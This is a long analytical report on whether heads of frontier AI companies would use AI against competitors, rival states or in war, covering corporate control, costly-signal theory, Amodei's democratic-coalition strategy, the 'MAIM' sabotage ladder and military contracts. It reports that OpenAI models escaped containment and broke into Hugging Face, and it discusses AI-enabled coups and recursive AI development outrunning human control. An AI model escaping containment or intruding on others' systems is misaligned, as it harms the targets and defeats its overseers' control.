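# Would the leaders of AI companies use AI against rivals or in war?

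## What the question covers and how outsiders judge intentions

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, break into software and help armed forces find targets, so people now publicly debate the intentions of the few who run these companies. This report covers whether those leaders would use AI against their competitors, and whether they would use it in a war or help a government do so. Both questions concern destructive use, which means any use of AI to kill, disable, sabotage or overpower others, legal or not.

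People arguing about this question often misunderstand each other because one side is thinking of a coup and the other of a defense contract. At least four acts need separate answers: supplying a military, helping one group of states overpower another, attacking a competing company, and seizing power for oneself.

### The four acts

AI companies already supply at least one military. Fortune (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported in March that the US military's campaign in Iran relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that incorporates Anthropic's model, Claude. Company leaders decide whether to sell and on what terms, while officers and officials decide whom to attack. The people harmed are those hit by the strike, including civilians if the target was wrong. Selling AI to one's own armed forces is usually legal, but each attack must still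 comply with the law of armed conflict, which prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, among other things. The military is mainly responsible for that compliance.

Helping one group of states overpower another is a larger ambition. The goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to overpower all opponents. Governments would make the final decision, since they command the armies and write the export rules, but company leaders could argue for such a policy, build the systems for it and withhold their models from the other side. Whole populations would bear the consequences. Whether this is legal depends on the means. A country may legally build more than its rivals and refuse to sell them chips. But the United Nations Charter prohibits force against another state except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, and wanting to stay ahead in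 AI is not self-defense on any ordinary reading. Lawyers disagree about the legality of cyber operations that destroy little or nothing.

A chief executive and a few engineers could decide to attack a competing company without involving any government. The attack would harm the rival and then its customers. Breaking into a competitor's computers or damaging them is a crime in the United States and most other countries. Journalists also write of "attacks" when one company cuts off another's access to a model, hires away its staff or undercuts its prices. Those are ordinary competition unless they violate a contract or antitrust law.

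Anyone seizing power for themselves today would probably do it through an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people use AI to do work that once required many soldiers, police, censors and clerks. The person who decides to attempt it could be the head of an AI company, a scenario for which some researchers have published probabilities, or a politician whom a company head helps. Everyone living under the affected government would be worse off. Practically every legal system treats such a seizure as a grave crime, but the threat of punishment deters less than it might because whoever succeeds can write the next laws.

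### Who controls the companies

Three of the four acts depend heavily on who can give orders inside a company, and that varies a lot among the five companies.

As of November 2026, Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The company is still private, but it filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that its executives have been considering a stock market listing in 2027.

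Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreements over how to develop and manage AI. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, the seven founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) also reports from the prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors, but the founders can dissolve it if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders supports them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of three other founders,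 people he has worked with for years, to outvote the other shareholders.

Google belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with extra votes and Sundar Pichai became chief executive in 2019. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and controls it, also through shares with extra votes. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and in 2026 merged it into SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he also controls. The intentions of Meta and SpaceX are therefore close to those of the men who control them.

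### Plans, willingness and capability

Public discussion often confuses plans, conditional willingness and capabilities. A person who plans an act has decided to do it and has begun to arrange the means. A person who is conditionally willing has not decided to act but would if the occasion arose. A capability is only the power to act, whatever its holder wants.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. The incident shows that a frontier developer's systems can breach another AI company, but it doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI wanted this. TheWrap describes the activity as unauthorized. California's attorney general has sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to contain its experimental systems adequately, which OpenAI disputes. That allegation is about poor control, and a prosecutor would need evidence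 of instructions, a chosen target or a motive to show a plan.

Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon show that its leaders were willing to supply a military under conditions. In January 2026 the Pentagon sought unrestricted access to Claude. Anthropic opposed using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract as a result. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* summarizes the dispute. Anthropic's leaders had not planned a war or chosen anyone to attack. Outsiders also can't judge from the leaders' willingness how well Claude identifies targets, which only testing can establish.

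In an essay OpenAI published on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Altman, Brockman and the company call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. This open plan to build something enormously powerful is not enough to show a wish to dominate, though some critics infer one from it. The company may never manage to build superintelligence, and the plan doesn't establish what the owners would do with it. In the same essay, they propose limits on how far such a system may surpass people.

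Willingness is harder to establish than capability or plans. Engineers can test a capability, and investigators can sometimes find a plan in memos and budgets, but a disposition to act in circumstances that have not yet arisen leaves few traces. Political scientists face the same difficulty when they study states. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) sorts states into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo powers. An opportunistic state wants more power but does not actively pursue it. It may have contingent plans, but it holds back while it expects to lose a lot by acting. In a quiet period, it looks to outsiders much like a status quo power, which is content with what it has. An AI executive who would use a decisive lead gained by chance would be similarly hard to tell from one who never would.

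### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, even if it is false. Yarhi-Milo, writing about states, gives the reason for discounting it. Benign and malign states can both take an action if they lose nothing by it, so the action doesn't help an observer tell them apart. In September 2026 Altman warned in a post that AI progress could go very badly if power became concentrated in a single person or company. The post doesn't reveal his intentions, because someone who hoped to hold that power would write the same thing as someone who feared that outcome.

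Words alone sometimes reveal intentions. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threat between states can damage their whole relationship, so a government that knows this and threatens anyway shows that it cares a lot about the issue. By the same reasoning, an executive's hostile or embarrassing statement can be more informative than a reassuring one, because the executive had a reason to keep quiet.

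A costly signal is an act whose costs would deter someone with different intentions from imitating it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of sending one. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish them if they break it, or sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. Leaders who keep their commitment avoid the punishment, but all leaders who sink costs bear them, whether honest or not. Sunk costs therefore separate honest leaders from dishonest ones only if the dishonest have less reason to bear them.

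Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more: installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs up front but can partly recover through later conduct. In his experiments, each of the four mechanisms made a signal more believable when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when the cost was low.

Robert Jervis had drawn a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are statements or actions that an actor can easily use to convey an image of itself. Indices are features or acts that are too burdensome, or too integral to what the actor is, to fake. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), treats the pair as the origin of what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The two pairs match closely but not exactly, because an index need not be a message. For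 example, an analyst might treat unrest inside a country as an index of coming aggression, on the theory that troubled governments start wars to distract their citizens, but no government stages unrest to send that message.

For AI companies, useful indices include where the money comes from and what leaders tell their own staff. Brockman wrote to OpenAI's employees in late 2026 that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue", in a memo that CNBC saw and Mint reported. He also told them to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission. The memo is better evidence of commercial pressure than a public essay would be, because employees have to act on it, but it is imperfect because executives know that memos leak. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI would sell weapons software, since a company that needs revenue might sell only chatbots.

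Yarhi-Milo studied how observers use such evidence, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: American judgments of Soviet intentions under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and British judgments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Political leaders often disregarded costly signals and relied on their own theories, expectations and vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons. She did not try to settle whether any of them judged correctly. People judging AI executives can also disregard costly signals, dismissing almost any sacrifice as a maneuver if they already think an executive is dangerous, or ignoring his contracts if they have met and liked him.

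### Signals from AI companies

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this theory to AI. It matched each of the four mechanisms with measures that governments or companies could adopt. A public promise to test models ties the hands of whoever makes it. Building a testing facility is a sunk cost, and tracking the use of AI chips in data centers is an installment cost. Investing in models whose inner workings people can interpret is a reducible cost, since later gains may offset it.

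Their case study of private companies compared decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023 with a "system card", a long account of the model's risks. Researchers received the document well, but the authors thought it had largely failed to signal a commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had set off a rush in which Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. Anthropic had given up revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company released something comparable. The authors classed this as an "installment cost" and concluded that it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was criticizing her own organization, which if anything makes the criticism more believable.

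There are two reasons to discount the favorable half somewhat. A young company may delay a product because the product is unfinished or because the company lacks the computers to serve many customers, and outsiders can't tell such a delay from a well-intentioned one. What somebody gave up in 2022 is also weak evidence about what he would give up now, because much more money is at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, and each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, NPR reports.

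CSET also warned that companies may count costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. The pause may well have hurt it competitively, as the company has since said, but it came two months after the breach of Hugging Face, when even a purely self-interested management would have had good reason to stop and fix things. Because the pause concerned accidents, it also has little bearing on whether OpenAI's leaders would accept a deliberate destructive use of AI.

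### An example in odds

The difference between cheap and costly evidence can be put in numbers. All the figures that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Call a leader sincere if he really would refuse a profitable military use of AI, and suppose that an outsider starts by giving this a 20% chance. That is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a sincere leader would act this way ÷ chance that an insincere leader would)

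Suppose the leader signs a public pledge, and that 90% of sincere leaders and 70% of insincere ones would do the same. The ratio is 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.29, and the probability that he is sincere rises from 20% to about 24%. Now suppose he instead gives up a large contract, which 50% of sincere leaders and 5% of insincere ones would do. The ratio is 10, the odds become 10 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 71%. In a group of 100 leaders, 20 of them sincere, 10 sincere leaders and 4 insincere ones would give up the contract, so 10 of those 14 would be sincere.

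The same assumptions also show what to conclude when a leader does not act.

| What the leader does | Sincere leaders who would | Insincere leaders who would | Probability of sincerity, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Declines to sign | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Gives up the contract | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Keeps the contract | 50% | 95% | 12% |

Declining the pledge changes the estimate much more than signing it does, because nearly everybody signs.

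The result in the contract case depends mostly on the estimate that 5% of insincere leaders would give up the contract, which is the number an outsider knows least about. An insincere leader might also give it up because his best engineers threatened to resign, or because he expected the publicity to win him other customers. If 20% of insincere leaders would do so, the ratio drops from 10 to 2.5, and the probability that the leader is sincere reaches only about 38%. So anyone who cites a sacrifice as proof of good intentions has to ask what else the leader stood to gain by it.

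The calculation also applies to only one act. A leader who turns down a military contract gives evidence about whether he would supply a military. The same refusal might be no evidence about whether he would seize power, or even slight evidence that he would, since someone who wanted to keep the strongest AI for himself would also have a motive to refuse it to a government.

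## Plans aimed at rival states: the democratic coalition and the sabotage of rival AI projects

Dario Amodei has argued since 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain a commanding lead over autocracies, above all China. His essays are the most detailed public account by a company head of how one group of states might overpower another, though he presents the aim as the defense of democracy. Alexandr Wang, who later became head of AI at Meta, co-authored a March 2025 paper with nearly the opposite message, that a state seeking such a lead should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI projects. Both men were advising governments while running companies that sell to governments.

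### Amodei's strategy

The strategy rests on Amodei's forecast, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), that "powerful AI" might be only a year or two away. By this he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes the military implications. A government with 100 million such geniuses could assign 10 million each to strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence, and still have 60 million left. A three-year lead in AI would be a decisive strategic advantage, and Amodei compared a country that far behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.

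He also expects a lead in AI to grow, because each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever starts this loop first may be hard to catch. He most fears that the Chinese Communist Party will start it first. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. With AI, a ruler could do without such people, and if the same ruler also had military superiority abroad, Amodei thinks the result could be a global totalitarian dictatorship. He also lists democratic governments and, further down, AI companies such as his own as possible abusers.

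The first step is to deny the Chinese Communist Party advanced chips, chip-making machines and data centers. Amodei calls this perhaps the most important single measure, and likens selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He expects China to make its own chips eventually, but thinks the embargo would delay it by a few years, and that democracies could use part of that time to build their own AI more carefully and still finish ahead.

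*2028*, a paper Anthropic published in May 2026, cited an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers stay close to American ones by smuggling chips and by remotely using banned chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. They also train their own models on the outputs of American models without consent, a practice called distillation. Anthropic wants the US government to stop all three practices.

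Amodei also wants democracies to arm themselves with AI. He says this is why Anthropic supplies American and allied defense and intelligence agencies, and he names Ukraine and Taiwan as especially urgent cases. He would allow every use of AI for national defense except those that would make democracies more like their adversaries.

The chips and the weapons are meant to give democracies predominance. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits as the carrot. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually prefer to stop competing with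 democracies and "not fight a superior foe". If all went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that a coalition with predominance in powerful AI could defend itself, contain the autocracies that hold out and limit their abuses. The June essay describes the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefenses. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. To join, the Chinese Communist Party would have to dismantle much of the surveillance of its own citizens, which it presumably considers necessary for staying in power. Amodei expects some regimes to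 refuse, and the coalition would then be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" them.

Anthropic hopes that American companies will lead China's by 12 to 24 months by 2028, compared with an estimated several months today. Even that lead would be shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison with the swordsmen. But if AI sped up AI research tenfold, the leader would make three years' progress in 3.6 months, and even today's gap could become decisive if the country behind had no such speedup. Nobody knows whether a speedup of that size will come, so the number of months between two countries is a poor guide to how much danger the one behind is in.

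### Attack, deterrence or containment

Amodei comes closest to stating an offensive aim in the January essay, where he wants AI to help democracies' spy agencies "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He adds that, ultimately, democracies can respond to autocratic threats only if they "match and outclass them militarily".

He doesn't say what the intelligence services would do. His words could cover both helping dissidents get past censors and paralyzing a government ministry. In the 2024 essay, Amodei imagined a milder approach, with AI services that dictators could not block, including one that would give everyone an adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He thought this might help dissidents across the world, though any government targeted this way would call it subversion.

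Amodei names an opponent, but he does not propose a first strike, an invasion or an overthrow by force, and he would treat certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. Much of what he proposes is ordinary deterrence. Anthropic's paper likewise describes an overwhelming American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression.

Deterrence, however, only means getting an opponent to refrain from something. Amodei also wants autocracies to stop competing and accept the coalition's terms. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure compellence, and he thought it harder than deterrence because the opponent has to give way visibly. The strategy as a whole is best described as containment plus hard bargaining from a position of superiority. Only the covert operations are offensive from the start. But the strategy would also leave the coalition able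 to attack later, and Chinese planners have to consider that ability as well as the coalition's current intentions.

Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would keep anyone safe, though those planners might hope to rely on them. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that watch for launches. A conqueror might also rely on surveillance and propaganda alone, so that a nuclear response was never obviously appropriate. And a government facing a swarm of drones might not be willing to start a nuclear war over it, so the attacker could go ahead despite the threat of nuclear retaliation.

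He wrote this as a warning to democracies, and he advises those with nuclear weapons to protect their arsenals better. But all of these reasons apply equally to a Chinese or Russian arsenal facing an American AI. He grants that the nuclear deterrent may hold and says only that the stakes are too high to rely on it. A Chinese planner who shared this modest doubt would have a strong motive to prevent American predominance.

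The essays deserve some weight as evidence of what Amodei himself wants, because talk of degrading foreign governments invites criticism and because he has kept to the same line for two years. Current Affairs, for example, accused him of refining a terrible power in order to hand it to "the world's most lethal military machine". In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world (Amodei and Pottinger 2025). A year later Amodei was still asking for stricter chip controls, although he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected them.

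However, Amodei's position also benefits his company. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a government preparing for a contest with China buys more AI. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Speaking out also seems to have done little harm. Many people warned Amodei that disagreeing with the government would bring unfavorable treatment, but by his own account Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. The essays are therefore decent evidence that he believes in democratic predominance, but weak evidence of how much he would sacrifice for it or how far he would let a government go to get it.

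### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from much the same forecast and expect a standoff. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which prepared training data for AI developers and worked for the US military.

They write about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might gain one of two kinds of superiority. The first is "subnuclear dominance", in which it could subdue opponents, for example by destroying their power grids in a sudden cyberattack, but their nuclear weapons would still deter the most extreme attacks. The second is a "strategic monopoly", in which it could also neutralize their nuclear weapons, for instance by making the oceans transparent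 enough to find every submarine, and could then decide whether other states survived. A strategic monopoly is the most complete form of decisive strategic advantage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* then considers a state watching a rival approach this point. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The watching state has reason to stop the project either way, and it can't rely on the rival's promises of good behavior. The rival will expect sabotage, so it has little reason to begin. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a policy.

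They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think humans would probably lose control of such a process if it were started at full speed with present safeguards.

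A state that wanted to stop a rival could choose among measures of increasing severity. The authors arrange them as a ladder:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI developer's internal messages, spying on staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), quietly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
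| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many data centers, threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI |

Covert sabotage is attractive because training is unpredictable even without interference, so developers may blame a disappointing model on bad luck or a bug. The paper compares such operations to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and says strikes on data centers are probably unnecessary.

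Defending the largest data centers by putting them deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total bill to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not protect against disloyal employees. The paper recommends instead that states agree not to build such defenses, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses so that both stayed vulnerable. It also recommends building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

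States carry out every act on this ladder, through their spies, hackers and armed forces, and the companies are the targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state would need only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most of them. The paper's argument from national survival doesn't excuse a company that does the same to a competitor, so Wang's signature is not evidence that he would sabotage OpenAI or Anthropic. It does show that Wang, who went on to lead AI development at Meta, considered attacks on data centers a reasonable tool of government. The same reasoning applies to China, so this includes Chinese attacks on American data centers.

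Wang and Schmidt had both recently sounded more like Amodei. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the AI war. A month earlier, the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), which Schmidt co-wrote, had urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The two men may not have changed their minds, since Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make more of its own chips, adopt AI-enabled weapons and compete hard. They oppose a bid for monopoly, in particular a proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They argue that satellites would easily find the site, that a large share of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would not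 wait passively for the United States to win and dictate terms.

Unlike a Manhattan Project, Amodei's coalition has no single laboratory and offers outsiders a share of the benefits. But Hendrycks and colleagues also expect superpowers to reject any large disadvantage in AI, and a lead of one or two years when AI becomes transformative would surely count as large.

### Objections and replies

If they are right, a bid for predominance invites the attack it is supposed to prevent. They point out that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither of Anthropic's two scenarios has China respond to falling behind with force. In the one where the United States is far ahead, it gains leverage to win China's cooperation. In the one where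 China has nearly caught up, Chinese hackers penetrate critical systems around the world and Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

Anthropic argues that a lead is better than a close race, in which companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to impose rules for fear of falling behind. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. This is a serious argument about accidents and careless releases, but it doesn't address the worry about a pre-emptive attack. The historical evidence on that worry is mixed. The United States did not in the end attack China's nuclear program, and when states have attacked such programs, as with Stuxnet, the target had no bomb. Since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, open strikes on data centers seem unlikely,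 but espionage and quiet sabotage seem likely enough.

Other critics doubt that either country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since only months separate them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that company heads are planning for such a recursion. They quote Sam Altman on the prospect of doing a decade of research in a year or a month. They argue that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

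Iskander Rehman and colleagues, at the RAND Corporation, raise a more awkward problem. A state that halts its project loses the project, and so does a state whose project is sabotaged. Why not carry on and hope? Suppose that success is worth 100 to a government, that the project costs 5, and that rivals would manage to sabotage it 90% of the time. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The government can still expect

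0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

from going ahead, and nothing from stopping. Now suppose that the saboteurs also inflict a further loss of 10, by hitting other things the government values. The expected result becomes

0.1 × 100 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4

and stopping is better. On these assumptions sabotage deters a determined state only if it hurts more than the AI project, and that means the upper rungs of the ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

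Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even when it fails to deter. A state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research, and it might choose less alarming methods. They also don't believe that a state would continue in the face of the robust response they describe. That belief is hard to share with much confidence, given how much a state would stand to gain by their own account.

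Sabotage also requires knowing what to sabotage and when. Jason Ross Arnold warned that states can't see well into one another's AI projects and that sudden jumps in capability could surprise them. Rehman and colleagues feared attacks based on poor intelligence. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give months to years, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their scheme. The last point is true but doesn't answer the objection, because their scheme depends more than most on each side knowing what the other is doing.

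Their remedy is inspection by AI systems, which might one day examine a data center's code on site and report only whether it complies with an agreement, without revealing any secrets. The original paper calls this speculative but increasingly plausible. Until then, the proposal relies on espionage for visibility, which conflicts with Amodei's call for laws that require AI companies to protect their model weights and work with the government against major threat actors. If American companies succeeded in keeping out Chinese spies, China would know less about their progress and might fear the worst.

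Another objection is that sabotage could escalate. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state pursuing total dominance is the coercive one, and that the others are defending themselves. Few international lawyers would call this self-defense, since most of them allow force before an attack only when the attack is imminent. The practical part of the reply is better. If every government knows the steps by which a conflict would escalate, it is less likely to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. The red lines need not be exact, either. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold.

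But Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that sabotage deters even if nobody can tell who did it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that early, limited sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A training run that fails for no apparent reason doesn't warn the developers, because they may never learn that anyone interfered. To warn a rival, a saboteur has to make the damage noticeable and let the rival know who caused it, which gives up the secrecy that made the lower rungs safe.

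Some critics reject Amodei's coalition for reasons largely unrelated to sabotage. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation at home but finds his international plan weak. Ryan argues that a pathogen designed with AI would spread across the coalition's borders, that a closed coalition can't inspect the places it most needs to see, and that states have little reason to follow rules they had no part in writing. He notes that the nuclear age produced alliances, but also a non-proliferation treaty and an inspection agency built for rivals as well as friends. He concedes that inspection is difficult. Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft.

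The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AI that surpasses humans, so whichever side won the race would lose along with everyone else. In January 2026 Amodei replied to such arguments that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped, and that there was no meaningful way to enforce a halt. His position has since shifted somewhat, and in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he included global cooperation among the steps he wanted. His January reply was strongest against a pause that nobody could verify, so it is weaker against Ryan, who wants states to start designing the means of verification now.

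### Other company heads on China and the United States

The other leaders have said less, and most of them have talked more about markets than about power. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that American AI was ahead of China's, but not by a long time. That August he told reporters that he was worried about China but doubted that export controls would be enough. Like Amodei, he wants America to lead, but he lacks Amodei's confidence in export controls as the main way to achieve that. A close race also gives OpenAI a good argument for getting help with the enormous numbers of chips and data centers it needs.

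Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind. He has emphasized cooperation between countries more than the others have, and has several times suggested an international research center for advanced AI modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the same idea as a less-cited form of monopoly that has drawn less interest from policymakers. Governments show no sign of building such a center, so Hassabis risks little by proposing it.

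Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that the world would settle on one open-source standard for AI, and that it should be American for the sake of national advantage. Meta was then the leading American company giving its models away, so his view of the national interest closely matched his business plan. His view also conflicts with Amodei's, because anyone in China can download an open model.

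Leaders of Chinese developers have spoken mostly about their shortage of chips. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that Chinese companies had at most a one-in-five chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Anthropic cites executives at top Chinese laboratories who worry about falling further behind for lack of computing power, and quotes one at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic has an obvious reason to collect such remarks, but they are more believable than boasts would be, because admitting to being behind is embarrassing for an executive. The remarks don't show whether these executives would help their government use AI against another country. People who run companies under the Communist Party can hardly discuss that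 in public, so an executive would probably say nothing whether he opposed military use of his models or was already supplying the army.

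## How military use became accepted, and what the models did in Venezuela and Iran

American executives have publicly changed their policies on military work, unlike executives in China. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each dropped or loosened a written ban. By July 2025 four developers had Pentagon contracts, and early in 2026 American forces reportedly used Claude in Venezuela and Iran.

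### From bans to contracts

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, at first mostly to analyze drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That June, Sundar Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", nor surveillance tools that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

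OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" by name until January 10, 2024. The new version still banned customers from using OpenAI's models to harm people or develop weapons, but an army could now use them for other purposes. OpenAI gave the example of cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By December 2024, OpenAI was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones.

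Meta's rules for Llama, its free, downloadable models, also prohibited military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defense agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. A few days earlier, news had come out that researchers tied to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorized but couldn't stop it, because a downloaded model runs on the user's own computers. The exception therefore changed little about who could use Llama, but it put Meta openly on the American side.

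In February 2025 Google deleted its list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Google now promises to go ahead only where it judges that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

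Pichai ran Google on both occasions. The company backed his pledge by giving up a contract in 2018, but nothing bound him to keep it when circumstances changed.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" tools, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The office's head wanted them for warfighting as well as for intelligence and business systems, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The Pentagon named no missions. xAI won its award days after its chatbot, Grok, produced antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". DefenseScoop asked whether the Pentagon had checked the four models for safety before signing, but did not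 get a full answer.

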